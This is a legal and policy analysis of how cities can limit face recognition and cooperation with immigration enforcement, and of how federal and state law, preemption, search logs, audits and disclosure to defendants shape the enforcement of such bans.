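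Indirect regulation faces similar legal challenges. In late 2025, Illinois restricted civil immigration arrests around courthouses and let people sue officers who violate their rights during immigration enforcement. The federal government challenged both laws. US District Judge David Dugan found that the government had "plausibly pled a cause of action for unlawful regulation and unlawful discrimination," according to Law & Crime. He was deciding only whether the case could continue, so the laws may still be upheld. Still, a city that tried to let residents sue agents over face scans should expect the same challenge.

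Congress could consent to local regulation of federal agents, but under *United States v. Washington* it would have to do so clearly.

### San Francisco's exemption for its airport and port

San Francisco's supervisors recognized part of this limit when they wrote the first ban in 2019. For the face recognition ban only, they excluded "federally-regulated facilities at the Airport or Port" from the definition of "City Department." The Japan Civil Liberties Union, which has translated the chapter into Japanese, prints the clause among the definitions.

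The ban applied to city departments, so the supervisors did not need this exemption to protect federal agents, such as a CBP officer who compares a traveler's face with a passport photo. But the city owns the airport and runs the port, and federal security rules apply at both. Without the exemption, a city employee at the airport might have had to choose between a federal requirement to use face recognition and the city's ban on it.

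San Francisco's exemption for "federally-regulated" facilities is broader than it had to be. It covers whole facilities, whether or not a federal rule requires face recognition there, and the chapter doesn't define "federally-regulated." The city's own police patrol the airport, and an officer there could argue that the ban does not apply to an ordinary theft investigation in a terminal. A narrower clause could have exempted only face recognition that federal law requires.

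The clause also treats federal power as confined to particular places. That reasonably described how most people encountered federal face recognition in 2019. Mobile Fortify uses the same matching service as the airport, but an agent can carry it anywhere in San Francisco.

### Why the federal government cannot demand a city's help

The Constitution also limits the federal government through the anti-commandeering rule. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), two sheriffs challenged a federal law that required local police chiefs and sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers. The Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order state or local officers to carry out a federal program, however small the burden.

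*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) extended the rule to prohibitions. Congress had forbidden states to authorize sports betting, and the law's defenders argued that it did not require New Jersey to do anything. The Court saw no meaningful difference between ordering a state to pass a law and ordering it not to. So Congress cannot require a city council to help ICE or forbid it to vote against helping.

Together, the two rules let a city decline to help federal agents but not obstruct them, and the hard cases are about which of these a city has done. In 2025 the Justice Department sued Illinois, Chicago and Cook County over policies that limit their officers' help with immigration enforcement, arguing that the policies unlawfully interfered with federal work. US District Judge Lindsay Jenkins dismissed the suit on July 25, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State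 of Illinois*. Cutinello reported for The Daily Line that Jenkins reasoned that forcing the state to take part under the guise of preventing interference would circumvent the Constitution.

Her reasoning is persuasive where a city refuses to have its own employees help. Any such refusal makes ICE's work harder, so if that alone counted as interference, *Printz* would give cities little protection.

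### Refusing buildings, land and cameras

A city can keep federal agents out of the nonpublic areas of its buildings unless they have a judge's warrant or another legal right to enter, but it can't exclude them from a sidewalk, a park or the public lobby of city hall, where an agent with a phone can photograph whoever walks past.

It is harder to say whether a city can keep federal agents off its own land. In October 2025, Chicago Mayor Brandon Johnson ordered that immigration agents not use city-owned lots and garages as staging areas. The city has a good argument that an owner may refuse to lend its property. The federal government can reply that the order discriminates because it names immigration enforcement. A rule that reserved city lots for city business and applied to everyone would be legally safer.

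King County, Washington, lost a case of this kind after its executive tried to keep ICE deportation flights out of the county's airport by ordering that future leases bar companies there from servicing them. In *United States v. King County* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the order discriminated against the federal government and violated the agreement under which the county had received the airport. The county had tried to control private companies that ICE wanted to hire, while Illinois had only kept its own workers from helping.

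Live camera video is easier to withhold, because federal agents can watch it only if someone gives them access. A city council can forbid that access, much as San Francisco's police cut off outside users of their license plate data. This would keep agents from running the city's video through their software, but they could still scan faces with Mobile Fortify, which needs only a phone's camera.

### Withholding photos and data

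Withholding city photos would do little to weaken Mobile Fortify either, because the app relies on federal records, some of which came from local police. When a jail sends an arrested person's fingerprints to the FBI for a routine criminal check, the FBI shares them with DHS. A city could prevent this sharing only by giving up the check, which its own police need.

The data worth withholding is what helps agents find someone, such as recent video, license plate records or an address. A city can refuse an informal request for this data. ICE can then issue a subpoena, and if the city still refuses, ICE has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. The city must obey a valid court order even if its own ordinance forbids sharing the data.

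Promises to withhold data from ICE may be hard to keep in Louisiana. French notes that state law makes it a felony for local officials to reject a formal ICE request for cooperation. Council Member JP Morrell cited that law against the live face recognition proposal in New Orleans. Bryan Lagarde, who runs Project NOLA, said he would refuse ICE searches, but the ACLU of Louisiana answered that ICE could subpoena his data. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told French that such data is "very hard to wall off" from lawful government use.

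The most dependable protection is therefore not to collect the data. New Orleans has so far not launched its own live face recognition system. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that plans for one had stalled over fear of losing control of it to other agencies.

### The federal statute on immigration status

Section 1373 of Title 8 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 1996, forbids state and local governments to restrict their officials from sending immigration authorities "information regarding the citizenship or immigration status, lawful or unlawful, of any individual." It protects a Minneapolis clerk who chooses to tell ICE that someone has no visa, but it does not require the clerk to tell ICE anything or the city to ask residents about their status.

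The reach of Section 1373 depends on the word "regarding." The federal government has argued that the word covers facts that help agents find or detain someone, such as a home address or jail release date. In *United States v. California* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected that reading and limited the statute to information about a person's legal classification under immigration law. On the court's reading, the statute does not cover photos or camera recordings, because such images show what someone looks like or where they were. A city in the western states where that court's rulings apply therefore does not violate Section 1373 by forbidding its staff to send face images to ICE.

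Section 1373 may be invalid. It tells cities which rules they may not make, which is what *Murphy* forbids Congress to do. A federal judge in Chicago struck it down for that reason in *City of Chicago v. Sessions* (2018), and a judge in Philadelphia reached the same conclusion that year. But the appeals court in New York upheld the statute in 1999, before *Murphy*, and in 2020 it let the Justice Department make compliance a condition of police grants.

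*Murphy* makes the Chicago ruling the stronger one, but a cautious council can avoid relying on it by forbidding staff to share photos, video and location data and adding that nothing in the ordinance restricts sharing a person's immigration status. Many city policies already include such a sentence. The city gives up little, since its cameras don't record anyone's immigration status.

### Ending joint operations

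A city can also withdraw its officers from joint work with federal agents. Under *Printz*, the federal government cannot order the city to take part, though a state may require it to. Withdrawal keeps city officers from holding people still for agents to scan, or from using the similar app that CBP developed for local officers deputized by ICE, but federal agents can continue scanning without their help.

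City police will still end up at the same scenes as federal agents. If a crowd gathers around an immigration arrest, officers may have to direct traffic or protect people from injury. A council that doesn't want its police to help with scans should therefore write a rule for these encounters as well as for formal task forces. The rule could bar officers from helping an agent photograph people by stopping them, asking for their names or moving them into position.

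### Recording what agents do

A city can't require ICE to report its scans, since that would regulate federal work, but it can collect evidence without the agency's cooperation. City employees can film agents in public, and police can record when they see an agent scan someone. The city can also invite residents to submit videos and sworn accounts. These measures don't regulate how agents do their job, so they should survive a claim of immunity as long as nobody physically obstructs the work.

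Several federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects residents' right to record police in public. A related dispute involved Eyes Up, a private app that archives videos of ICE activity. AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026) reported that the federal government settled after a judge found that its demands to remove the app probably violated the creator's First Amendment rights.

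Such an archive has risks, since a video of an agent also shows the person being scanned and the neighbors watching. If the city stores the video, ICE can try to subpoena it. A written log of the time, place and agency may be enough for many purposes and exposes fewer people.

### The suit by Illinois and Chicago

Illinois and Chicago brought the most direct challenge by a state and city to Mobile Fortify when they sued DHS, ICE and CBP on January 12, 2026, over Operation Midway Blitz, an immigration operation that began in September 2025. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) labels the face scans a "Biometric Scanning Policy," one of several policies it calls unlawful. According to Biometric Update, its examples include a man who had told agents he was an American citizen. The complaint also describes the 15-year storage of scans as a registry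 of people inside the country.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*, the plaintiffs claimed that the federal agencies had violated the Tenth Amendment, acted without authority from Congress, and broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. They did not try to enforce a local ban. This approach avoids intergovernmental immunity because a federal court would be holding federal agencies to federal law.

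Plaintiffs must have standing, meaning they must show an injury of their own that the court can remedy. To get an order against future conduct, they must also face a real and immediate threat of harm on the day they sue. US District Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case on November 30, 2026, because Illinois and Chicago had filed too late. In her opinion, quoted in Raw Story's *Judge turns Trump court victory on its head* (2026), she wrote that by January the operation "had largely died down" and the administration had turned to Minnesota. She expressed no view on the merits, so the ruling leaves open whether the scans are legal.

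An earlier case had shown that the federal appeals court in Chicago might be strict about standing. In November 2025, Judge Ellis limited agents' use of force against protesters and journalists, but the appeals court froze her order because it doubted that the plaintiffs had standing. The plaintiffs then asked to dismiss their own case, according to WTTW News' *Judge Grants Voluntary Dismissal of Lawsuit Over Federal Agents’ Use of Force*.

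Minnesota, Minneapolis and St. Paul sued while the operation in their state was still under way, so timing was less of a problem. They argued that the operation violated the Tenth Amendment, partly because it forced local police to deal with the consequences. Judge Katherine Menendez refused to halt it at the end of January 2026. The suit challenged the whole deployment, which is harder to challenge than a single practice such as face scans.

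Illinois and Chicago have until February 1, 2027, to file a new complaint. Miller (2026) reported in *Isabel's afternoon roundup* that Ellis urged them to focus on policies in which they have "a direct interest" and which agents are actively enforcing when they file. The face scans could meet the second condition more easily than the Border Patrol's deployment if ICE's regular Chicago officers still use the app. A dated log of recent scans would help prove that they do.

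Showing a direct interest may be the bigger obstacle for Chicago. The federal government will still hold the photos years after the agents have left, but that mainly harms the people in them. Chicago would have to show that the scans harmed the city itself, for example because residents stopped reporting crimes or using clinics for fear of being scanned on the way. A resident whose face is in the database could have a simpler claim and could bring it without the city.

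## State and federal power over local surveillance laws

Illinois and Chicago had to use federal law against ICE because a local ban does not bind federal agents. A ban binds the city's own police, but only as far as the state allows. A state can cancel a local surveillance law, exempt certain officers from it, or apply similar rules to every city and county in the state. Congress can do some of this, but the Constitution protects cities from Congress much better than it protects them from their own states.

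### How preemption works

Preemption is the rule that a higher government's law overrides a conflicting local one. Express preemption occurs when the higher law explicitly overrides local rules, for example by providing that no city may restrict police use of face recognition. Implied preemption occurs when the higher law doesn't mention local rules but a court finds that they conflict with it, either because nobody could obey both or because the local rule would defeat the higher law's purpose. A court may also infer from how thoroughly the higher government has regulated a subject that its legislature meant to leave no room for local rules.

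Police can usually obey both a local ban on face recognition and state law, because most state laws permit face searches without requiring them. Boston's ban probably survives the Massachusetts statute for this reason. A court's ruling is harder to predict when the state law is long and detailed, because the legislature may have wanted the same rules everywhere or a minimum that cities could add to. The legislature could settle the question with one sentence in the statute stating which it intended.

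A state can expressly preempt a city council's rules for its own police, as Tennessee has done. After Memphis officers beat Tyre Nichols to death following a traffic stop in 2023, the city council barred police from stopping drivers for minor violations such as a broken taillight. In March 2024, the state overrode the ordinance with a law prohibiting such limits. A legislature could void a local face recognition ban in the same way.

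### Why a city's power depends on its state

The federal Constitution gives a city almost no protection from its own state. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania merge the city of Allegheny into Pittsburgh over the objections of Allegheny's residents, and held that a state may change or withdraw a city's powers as it pleases. The anti-commandeering rule doesn't protect a city from its state, because it limits only the federal government. Any further protection has to come from the state's constitution and laws.

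California's constitution lets a city with its own charter provide for the "regulation, and government of the city police force." The state can still override such a city on matters of statewide concern, and a court might decide that the sharing of police data between cities is one of them.

Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which a city has only the powers that the state has granted it or that those grants necessarily imply. A Virginia city council that wanted to ban face recognition would need a state law that let it do so.

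Missouri law puts the police in Kansas City and, since 2025, St. Louis under boards whose members are mostly appointed by the governor. Either city can pass a surveillance law for its departments, but the police could argue that it doesn't bind them because they answer to the board.

### San Francisco's sheriff and district attorney

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors governs a county as well as a city, so its surveillance law could in principle cover the sheriff and the district attorney. But both officials are elected, and California law protects some of their work from the board. Oakland's council could not have done the same, because the sheriff there belongs to a separate county government.

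Section 25303 of the California Government Code requires a county board to supervise county officers, but the board "shall not obstruct the investigative function of the sheriff." The district attorney's investigations and prosecutions get the same protection, though the board keeps control of both offices' budgets. The statute does not protect a city's police chief, which is one reason the supervisors could regulate the police more tightly.

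The statute doesn't define "obstruct." A sheriff could plausibly argue that waiting months for a committee to draft a policy would obstruct an urgent investigation, but it would be much harder to argue that an annual report would. The supervisors avoided the argument by letting each official claim an exemption.

Under section 19B.2(i) of the San Francisco Administrative Code, the official sends the written certification to the Controller, the city's financial officer and auditor. The certification includes either reasons or a declaration that giving them would obstruct the work. A copy goes to the clerk of the Board of Supervisors, and the board may hold a hearing and request that the official attend.

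The San Francisco Board of Supervisors cannot reject the certification under this subsection, so the exemption depends on the official's own judgment. Its main safeguard is publicity. An early draft by the board did not require the official to identify the tool, but the June 2019 version did, and it made the certification a public record.

The exemption can also lift the ban on face recognition. The ban applies to a "Department," which the chapter defines to exclude the sheriff and district attorney while they investigate or prosecute, if they have certified the tool. A district attorney who certified a face search program could have investigators run it and act on the results. If they passed a match to a police detective, the ban would still bind the detective, at least on the broad reading that the police department has adopted. The city's police and prosecutors work on the same cases,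 so this difference could be hard to maintain.

Subsection (j) adds that nothing in the chapter shall obstruct the legal powers and duties of the sheriff, the district attorney or the city's two chief probation officers. It is better understood as a fallback in case a court finds that another part of the chapter goes too far. A sheriff might argue that subsection (j) makes the certification unnecessary, but that reading is weak because it would leave subsection (i) with almost no effect.

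The district attorney's office has used the exemption at least once, in the letter it filed in February 2025. One known filing in more than five years suggests that the exemption has not replaced the ordinary approval process. But if an office used a tool without filing a letter, that use would not appear in this count.

### Virginia's three changes

Virginia has changed its rules on local police use of face recognition three times since 2021, and city councils had no vote on any of the changes. The 2021 law barred local and campus police from buying or deploying the technology unless a state statute expressly authorized it. Security Magazine's *Virginia's bill to ban facial recognition technology* reported that legislators approved the bill unanimously. It also quoted John Jones of the Virginia Sheriffs' Association, who complained that earlier versions had included a local option. Without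 that option, a city council could not permit its police to use face recognition.

The ban did not cover the Virginia State Police, who had their own facial recognition system, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022). The law also had no clause about requesting searches from other agencies, so local detectives who asked the State Police for a face search could argue that their own department had neither bought nor deployed anything.

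In April 2022, Virginia replaced the ban with rules that allowed face recognition and also covered the State Police. The bill had support from both parties, including 23 House Democrats, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). The police could not use the technology until the State Police published a model policy, due by January 1, 2023.

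The campus police version of the rules, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, listed 14 permitted purposes, such as identifying a crime suspect, a missing person or a witness. The software had to score at least 98% for correct matches in a federal test, with little variation between demographic groups. Police could not track an identified person in public in real time or use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant. An operator who broke the rules committed a misdemeanor. A campus department had to tell its university 30 days before buying a system, but did not need the university's consent.

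The Security Industry Association called Virginia's law the most stringent in the country on police use of the technology. That is fair for its accuracy test and criminal penalties, but not for its search threshold. Virginia required only reasonable suspicion of a crime, however minor, whereas Massachusetts normally requires a court order.

The 2022 law was set to expire on July 1, 2026, according to the *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a guide for prosecutors and police from the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council. The 2021 text came back into force that day, so local police again need a statute that expressly authorizes face recognition.

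| Period | Local and campus police | State Police |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to June 2022 | Forbidden to buy or deploy face recognition without express authorization by statute | Not covered |
| July 2022 to June 2026 | Allowed for listed purposes, once policies were in place | Allowed under similar rules |
| Since July 2026 | Forbidden again without express authorization by statute | Not covered |

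The return of the 2021 text also brought back its gap for the State Police and ended the duty to publish yearly reports. Those reports would have helped outsiders see whether anyone used the gap.

### How much Virginia's police used face recognition

Very few Virginia departments seem to have used the permission while they had it. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no local or campus department had reported any use in 2023 or 2024. The State Police had the software but also reported no use. They discontinued it in March 2024 and had not started using another product by April 2025.

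The department then surveyed 199 local and campus police departments and analyzed answers from 154. Its question also covered searches through another police agency, a commercial vendor or a federally funded information-sharing network, which are routes that often escape local bans. Three departments said they had used face recognition. Two had kept it out of their reports to protect ongoing investigations, as the law allowed, and the third did not know it had to report.

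The survey probably missed some informal requests. A chief answering for a whole department may not know that a detective emailed a photo to a friend in another agency, as some Austin detectives did. Still, the answers give little sign of heavy demand. The most common reason for not considering the technology was a lack of money, cited by 67 departments, and another 57 had never thought about it. Strict regulation was not the main obstacle, since only eight answers cited difficulty complying with the state's policy or reporting rules.

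The legislature had also asked for an analysis of accuracy across demographic groups. The department could not provide one because no searches had been reported, and the law expired without producing the evidence legislators had wanted.

### State laws that require help with immigration enforcement

The federal government cannot order a city's police to help ICE, but a state can. Texas passed a law in 2017 that bars cities and counties from prohibiting or materially limiting the enforcement of immigration laws. Officials who defy it risk fines and removal from office. A federal appeals court upheld most of the law in *City of El Cenizo v. Texas* (2018).

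The Texas law does not mention face recognition, but it could weaken Austin's ban. Suppose ICE asks an Austin officer to scan the face of someone the officer has stopped. If the ban prevents the scan, the state could argue that it materially limits immigration enforcement. Austin could reply that the ban applies to every kind of investigation and leaves officers free to help ICE in other ways. The city's argument is reasonable, but a police chief who could lose office if it failed might not want to test it.

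Some states now also require formal agreements with ICE. In 2025, Florida and Texas passed laws directing sheriffs who run jails to seek 287(g) agreements. An agreement limited to a jail regularly gives ICE information about people whom city police arrest, though it does not put deputized officers on the street with a face recognition app. A Texas city council could not prevent this, because the sheriff works for the county and follows state law.

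Virginia, by contrast, enacted requirements in 2026 for police agencies that make immigration enforcement agreements with the federal government, according to the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council. State law can therefore set conditions on these partnerships as well as compel them, and cities have to follow it in either case.

### Maine's law for state, county and local officials

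Unlike Virginia's ban, which left out the State Police, the Maine Legislature's *Facial surveillance* (2021) applies to state, county and municipal departments, their employees and elected officials. A Portland detective cannot avoid the law by asking a sheriff's deputy or a state trooper to run a private face search program, because it binds them too.

The statute forbids these officials to obtain, keep, possess, access, request or use a face recognition system or information from a search, so it applies whether they own or operate the system, request a search or receive the results. Like Boston's draft, the statute also bars departments from issuing a permit or making an agreement that authorizes an outsider to use face recognition, even for the outsider's own purposes. This clause would not stop a shop from using face recognition cameras on its own building if it needed no permit or agreement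 to do so.

Maine still allows face searches through a few government agencies. An officer investigating a serious crime needs probable cause to believe that the unidentified person in the image committed it. A serious crime normally means one punishable by at least a year in prison, though the definition includes some lesser offenses against people. Officers may also request a search to identify someone who is dead, missing or endangered.

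The request normally follows one of these routes:

- For a search within Maine, the officer asks the state's Bureau of Motor Vehicles.
- For a search by the FBI or another state's licensing agency, the officer asks the Maine State Police to make the request.
- In an emergency with an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the officer may ask the FBI or the other state's agency directly, then report the request to the State Police.

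Police in Maine do not need a court order to request a face scan, but they do need probable cause, a stricter test than the one in Massachusetts. A match alone cannot justify an arrest or a search. The State Police and the Bureau of Motor Vehicles must keep public logs of the requests, including who made each one, for which department and the crime under investigation. A 2013 law, since repealed, let the State Police refuse to confirm that they used face scans.

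Maine's law lets officials use evidence from a face search if the evidence relates to a specific crime. This exception is broader than the ACLU of Maine suggests when it calls the law's exceptions extremely limited. Boston's draft had almost the same exception. A Maine officer who asks a New Hampshire police department to run Clearview AI still violates the ban on requests, and the statute makes the resulting information inadmissible. But if the New Hampshire department sends a match unasked, the Maine officer can probably use it, even if there was no probable cause at the time of the search and the state's logs have no record of it.

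### What is known about Maine's results

There is little public evidence of how the Maine law has worked. The best-documented dispute is in Houlton, a town near the Canadian border. Officials there acknowledged that the town's cameras contain face recognition software but did not say whether they had actively used it, according to The County's *Documents reveal how Houlton has used its controversial surveillance system* (2025). The town requested no searches of the state's database in 2024.

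The lack of requests shows little about whether Houlton used software to recognize people on its cameras. A town with its own software would have less reason to ask the state for a search, and the state's logs would not record what that software did. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU told The County that the law allows police only to send the state a single image of a face for comparison. If he is right, Houlton could not lawfully use the software to recognize people on its own cameras.

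Houlton may have violated Maine law even if nobody ever switched the software on, because the state forbids departments to possess a face recognition system. The statute exempts phones and computers that recognize their owners, but it has no general exception for cameras with an unwanted feature, like the one San Francisco added for built-in software. The town could argue, as Boston's police could about BriefCam, that switched-off software does not "perform" face recognition.

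### Federal plans to override AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state and local rules on AI. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill in July by a vote of 99 to 1. The House text had no clear exception for a government's own use of AI, so opponents of Boston's ban could have argued that the moratorium applied to it.

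President Trump returned to the idea in an executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. He also called for a bill to preempt state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy, but not laws on "State government procurement and use of AI."

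An executive order cannot void a city ordinance by itself. Only the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress, or an agency rule authorized by Congress can preempt local law. If Congress followed the order's recommendation to exempt state government use of AI from preemption, most local face recognition bans would survive, because a police search is a government use of AI. The drafters would still need to make clear that "State government" includes cities and counties.

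The Constitution may protect these bans even if Congress left the exception out. In *Murphy v. NCAA*, the 2018 sports betting case, the Supreme Court said that a federal law can preempt state law only if it regulates private actors. A federal law that forbade Boston to restrict its police would regulate the city instead. Courts have also required very clear wording before reading a federal law to interfere with how a state runs its local governments.

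Local laws that bind private users have much less protection from federal preemption than bans on police use. Congress can regulate companies that sell or use face recognition, so it could override Portland, Oregon's ban on the technology in restaurants and shops. New York City's proposed limits on businesses would face the same risk. Preemption could therefore block the local laws that could stop a private camera network from scanning faces.

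### The proposed federal moratorium

Some members of Congress want to restrict face recognition nationally. Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, reported in September that their bill would require explicit authorization from Congress for federal biometric systems. The bill could stop ICE agents from scanning faces in Minneapolis, which the city cannot do. Its effect on the Mobile Fortify app would depend on whether existing statutes for airports and borders counted as authorization for scans on city streets.

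Moratorium bills introduced in Congress since 2020 would also withhold certain federal police grants from states and localities that did not have similar restrictions of their own. Congress cannot order a state to pass a ban, but it can often attach conditions to grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold a small share of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. In 2012 the Court rejected a threat to withhold all of a state's Medicaid money because it left states no real choice.

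A condition on police grants would probably be closer to the highway case, since these grants make up a small part of most police budgets. For the same reason, some states might give up the money and keep using face recognition. Cities in those states could still ban it for their own police if state law allowed, but officers could again ask neighboring agencies to run the searches for them.

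## How violations are found and what happens next

A ban on officers asking other agencies to run face searches for them has little effect if violations go unnoticed or have no consequences. These searches are easy to miss because the city buys no software, the other agency keeps any record of the search, and the person whose photo the officer sent may never hear about it. Outsiders can learn of a search from the department's own reports, search logs, an audit, a public records request, or information that prosecutors have to give a defendant.

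### Self-reports and the GAO findings

A department can report facts that no outsider has, such as a request an officer made by phone. San Francisco relies on these reports to disclose accidental face recognition matches. The City and County of San Francisco (2019) required them every year, but by September 2025 the city's code required them only every two years after the first report. If a department received a match just after filing a report, the public could go nearly two years without learning of it.

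A department also cannot report uses of surveillance technology that it does not know about. In its 2021 review of fourteen federal agencies, GAO found that only ICE had a way to track the outside face recognition systems its staff used, and ICE was still setting it up. One of the other thirteen agencies had to poll field staff, who answered from memory. Another first told GAO that its staff used no outside systems, then polled them and learned they had run more than 1,000 searches.

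The IRS's criminal investigators said they did not track outside systems because they did not own them. The Postal Inspection Service likewise said that a system's owner was responsible for governing its use. A city police department could give the same answer about searches it asks a neighboring agency to run. But that agency's log may record only that its own analyst ran a search. If the city department keeps no record either, nobody may be able to connect the search to the city.

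GAO told the thirteen agencies to track the outside systems their staff used and to assess the risks. By March 2026 eleven had a tracking mechanism, according to GAO. The other two, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, said the Justice Department had put its final policy on hold.

GAO asked only that agencies know which systems their staff used, so an agency could comply without counting searches. Some agencies went further. Postal inspectors, for example, must now enter the system's name, the date, the employee's name and the case number each time they use an outside tool. A city could require the same of any detective who asks another agency for help identifying a face.

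GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) found similar problems with training. Six federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches on commercial and nonprofit services before requiring any training. At the FBI, only 10 of the 196 staff who had accessed one service had completed face recognition training. The bureau has since made it mandatory. In 2026, GAO was still waiting for the Justice and Homeland Security departments to meet all the privacy requirements for these services.

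### Search logs

Flock's license plate system logs each search as it happens. The ACLU explained in October 2025 that the reason an officer types for a search stays permanently in the log of every department whose cameras the search covered. Reporters used these logs to find thousands of searches marked with words such as "ICE" or "immigration," and one by a Texas officer looking for a woman who had had an abortion.

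In the analysis of 11.4 million Flock searches, which the ACLU's article credits to EFF, more than 14% of the reason fields held only the word "investigation." Most of those searches were probably ordinary police work, but nobody reading the log could tell which ones weren't. The share of useless entries is higher than 14%, because that figure leaves out other vague reasons such as "crime."

Publicity about the logs may make them less reliable, because officers learn which words to avoid. The ACLU quotes a text message from an officer who was on a task force with federal agents and had lost access to a colleague's Flock account. Somebody had apparently typed "immigration" as a search reason, and the officer complained that this had brought "undue attention" to the account. The message also suggests that officers were sharing a login. If so, the log may name someone other than the person who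 searched.

Flock has tried to block forbidden searches automatically. According to the ACLU of San Diego and Imperial Counties' *Despite new updates, Flock's creepy cameras remain major civil liberties threat*, officers found they could get past its filter by typing "investigation" or even "hehehe." The company then replaced the text box with a menu of reasons, but an officer can pick an acceptable one even if it isn't true. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon negotiated a similar filter for his state's data and later called the agreement "meaningless."

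Requiring a case number is somewhat better, because a supervisor can check it against the case file. Outsiders usually can't, since the number alone doesn't show what the case is about. They may also be unable to see who ran a search. Signal Cleveland's *Cleveland may extend its Flock license plate reader contract* reports that Flock recently began removing names from the records of searches by outside agencies. It could then be hard for a city to notice that one officer elsewhere was running dozens of searches for ICE.

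Logs are least useful when one police department runs a face search for another. When an Austin detective emailed a photo to the police in Leander, the search ran on Leander's account. Austin had no log that could have recorded the search, so the only trace of it there was the email.

### Audits and public records requests

An outside auditor can question staff and demand files, which may uncover a practice that no log shows. The agency that found its 1,000 searches looked for them only because GAO had asked. But auditors often begin work after someone else has reported a problem. According to Maxwell, news coverage prompted the San Francisco Human Rights Commission to investigate outside access to plate data. The police department's own audit, disclosed in June 2026, did find searches that no reporter had found, though.

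Software may help with the volume of searches. Flock now offers a tool that flags unusual ones for a department to review, though Maxwell notes the ACLU's objection that nobody has independently evaluated it. The department also still decides whether to act on what the tool flags.

Public records requests can uncover violations even when no official decides to investigate. EFF used them to obtain logs of more than 12 million Flock searches by more than 3,900 agencies. Requests also produced many of the emails that exposed face searches in Austin and New Orleans. These emails are better evidence than a log because they can show who asked for a search and what the person wanted.

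The method fails if nobody kept a record, or if the record belongs to a private body such as Project NOLA. Police can often also withhold records of open investigations, so the public may learn of a search only years later, possibly after a defendant has pleaded guilty.

### Disclosure to defendants

Defendants have the strongest reason to look for a search borrowed from another agency, and a court can order prosecutors to answer their questions about it. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence that favors the defense and could affect the outcome. A face search can produce such evidence, for example by ranking another person as a closer match than the defendant.

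In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a defendant challenged a face search that police in another state had run. Police in West New York, New Jersey, were investigating a store robbery. The state's fusion center ran a photo and found no match, so detectives sent video to the New York City police, whose search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him from sets of photos. A New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defense details of the search, such as the software's error rates and the other candidates it had returned.

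Arteaga had asked for information, not for the court to throw out the evidence, and the ruling did not depend on a local ban. But it shows that police cannot avoid disclosure just because another city's officers ran the software. In *People v. Zuhdi A.*, the judge similarly held New York prosecutors responsible for records of the search that a fire marshal had run for detectives.

California's Harvey-Madden rule could also expose a borrowed search. If police arrest someone on information from another officer, the defense can make prosecutors prove that the information had a real and adequate source. A detective who wrote only that an outside agency had identified the suspect might have to explain how the agency did it. In June 2025 the rule came up in a San Francisco stolen car case involving a plate reader, but the judge refused to suppress the evidence, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judge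 Denies Motion to Suppress Evidence in Stolen Car Case Involving ALPR* (2025).

Disclosure helps only people who are charged, and only if the prosecutor is told about the search. Someone the police scanned and then ruled out gets no notice. An officer who writes "investigative means" in a report may keep the search from the prosecutor as well as the defense. Most criminal cases also end in plea deals, often before a judge rules on what prosecutors must disclose.

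### Enforcement in Boston and San Francisco

What happens after a violation is found depends mainly on the ordinance. Boston's face recognition ban has stronger enforcement rules than San Francisco's surveillance chapter.

| | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Data obtained in violation | The city must delete it on discovery, subject to other law | No general deletion rule |
| Hearings before city bodies | The city may not accept the data, or evidence derived from it | No exclusion rule |
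| Who may sue | "Any person" | "Any person affected" |
| Steps before suing | None | Written notice, then 30 days for the city to correct the violation |
| Attorneys' fees | The city pays if the plaintiff wins | The city pays if the plaintiff wins |
| Staff discipline | Retraining, suspension or termination are possible | Each tool's policy must set out sanctions |

In either city, a court can order the government to stop a practice or perform a legal duty, or it can declare what the law requires. Neither ordinance provides for money damages. Being able to recover attorneys' fees is therefore important, because few people could afford to sue over a search that caused them no financial loss. The Boston City Council committee added the fee clause during drafting so that "ordinary citizens" could enforce their rights.

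San Francisco's notice rule works for a continuing problem, such as a camera without an approved policy, which the city can fix by switching the camera off. It works badly for a face search that is already over, because the police could delete the result, retrain the officer and say they had corrected the violation. That might leave nobody able to sue, though the city must still post a notice describing what it corrected if the allegation proves true.

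The word "affected" creates a second obstacle in San Francisco. The person in the photo is affected but may not know about the search, while groups that do know may have to prove that it affected them. Secure Justice's 2024 suit could test this. Boston addresses the problem by declaring that every violation "constitutes an injury" and letting anyone sue, though a state judge might still require the plaintiff to have a personal stake.

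Boston's deletion rule could destroy evidence that would help a defendant, such as a forbidden search result that points to someone other than the man police later charge. The words "subject to applicable law" should prevent this, because the Constitution requires prosecutors to disclose such evidence. The city could make the rule safer by having police lock the data away from investigators and notify the defense before deleting anything.

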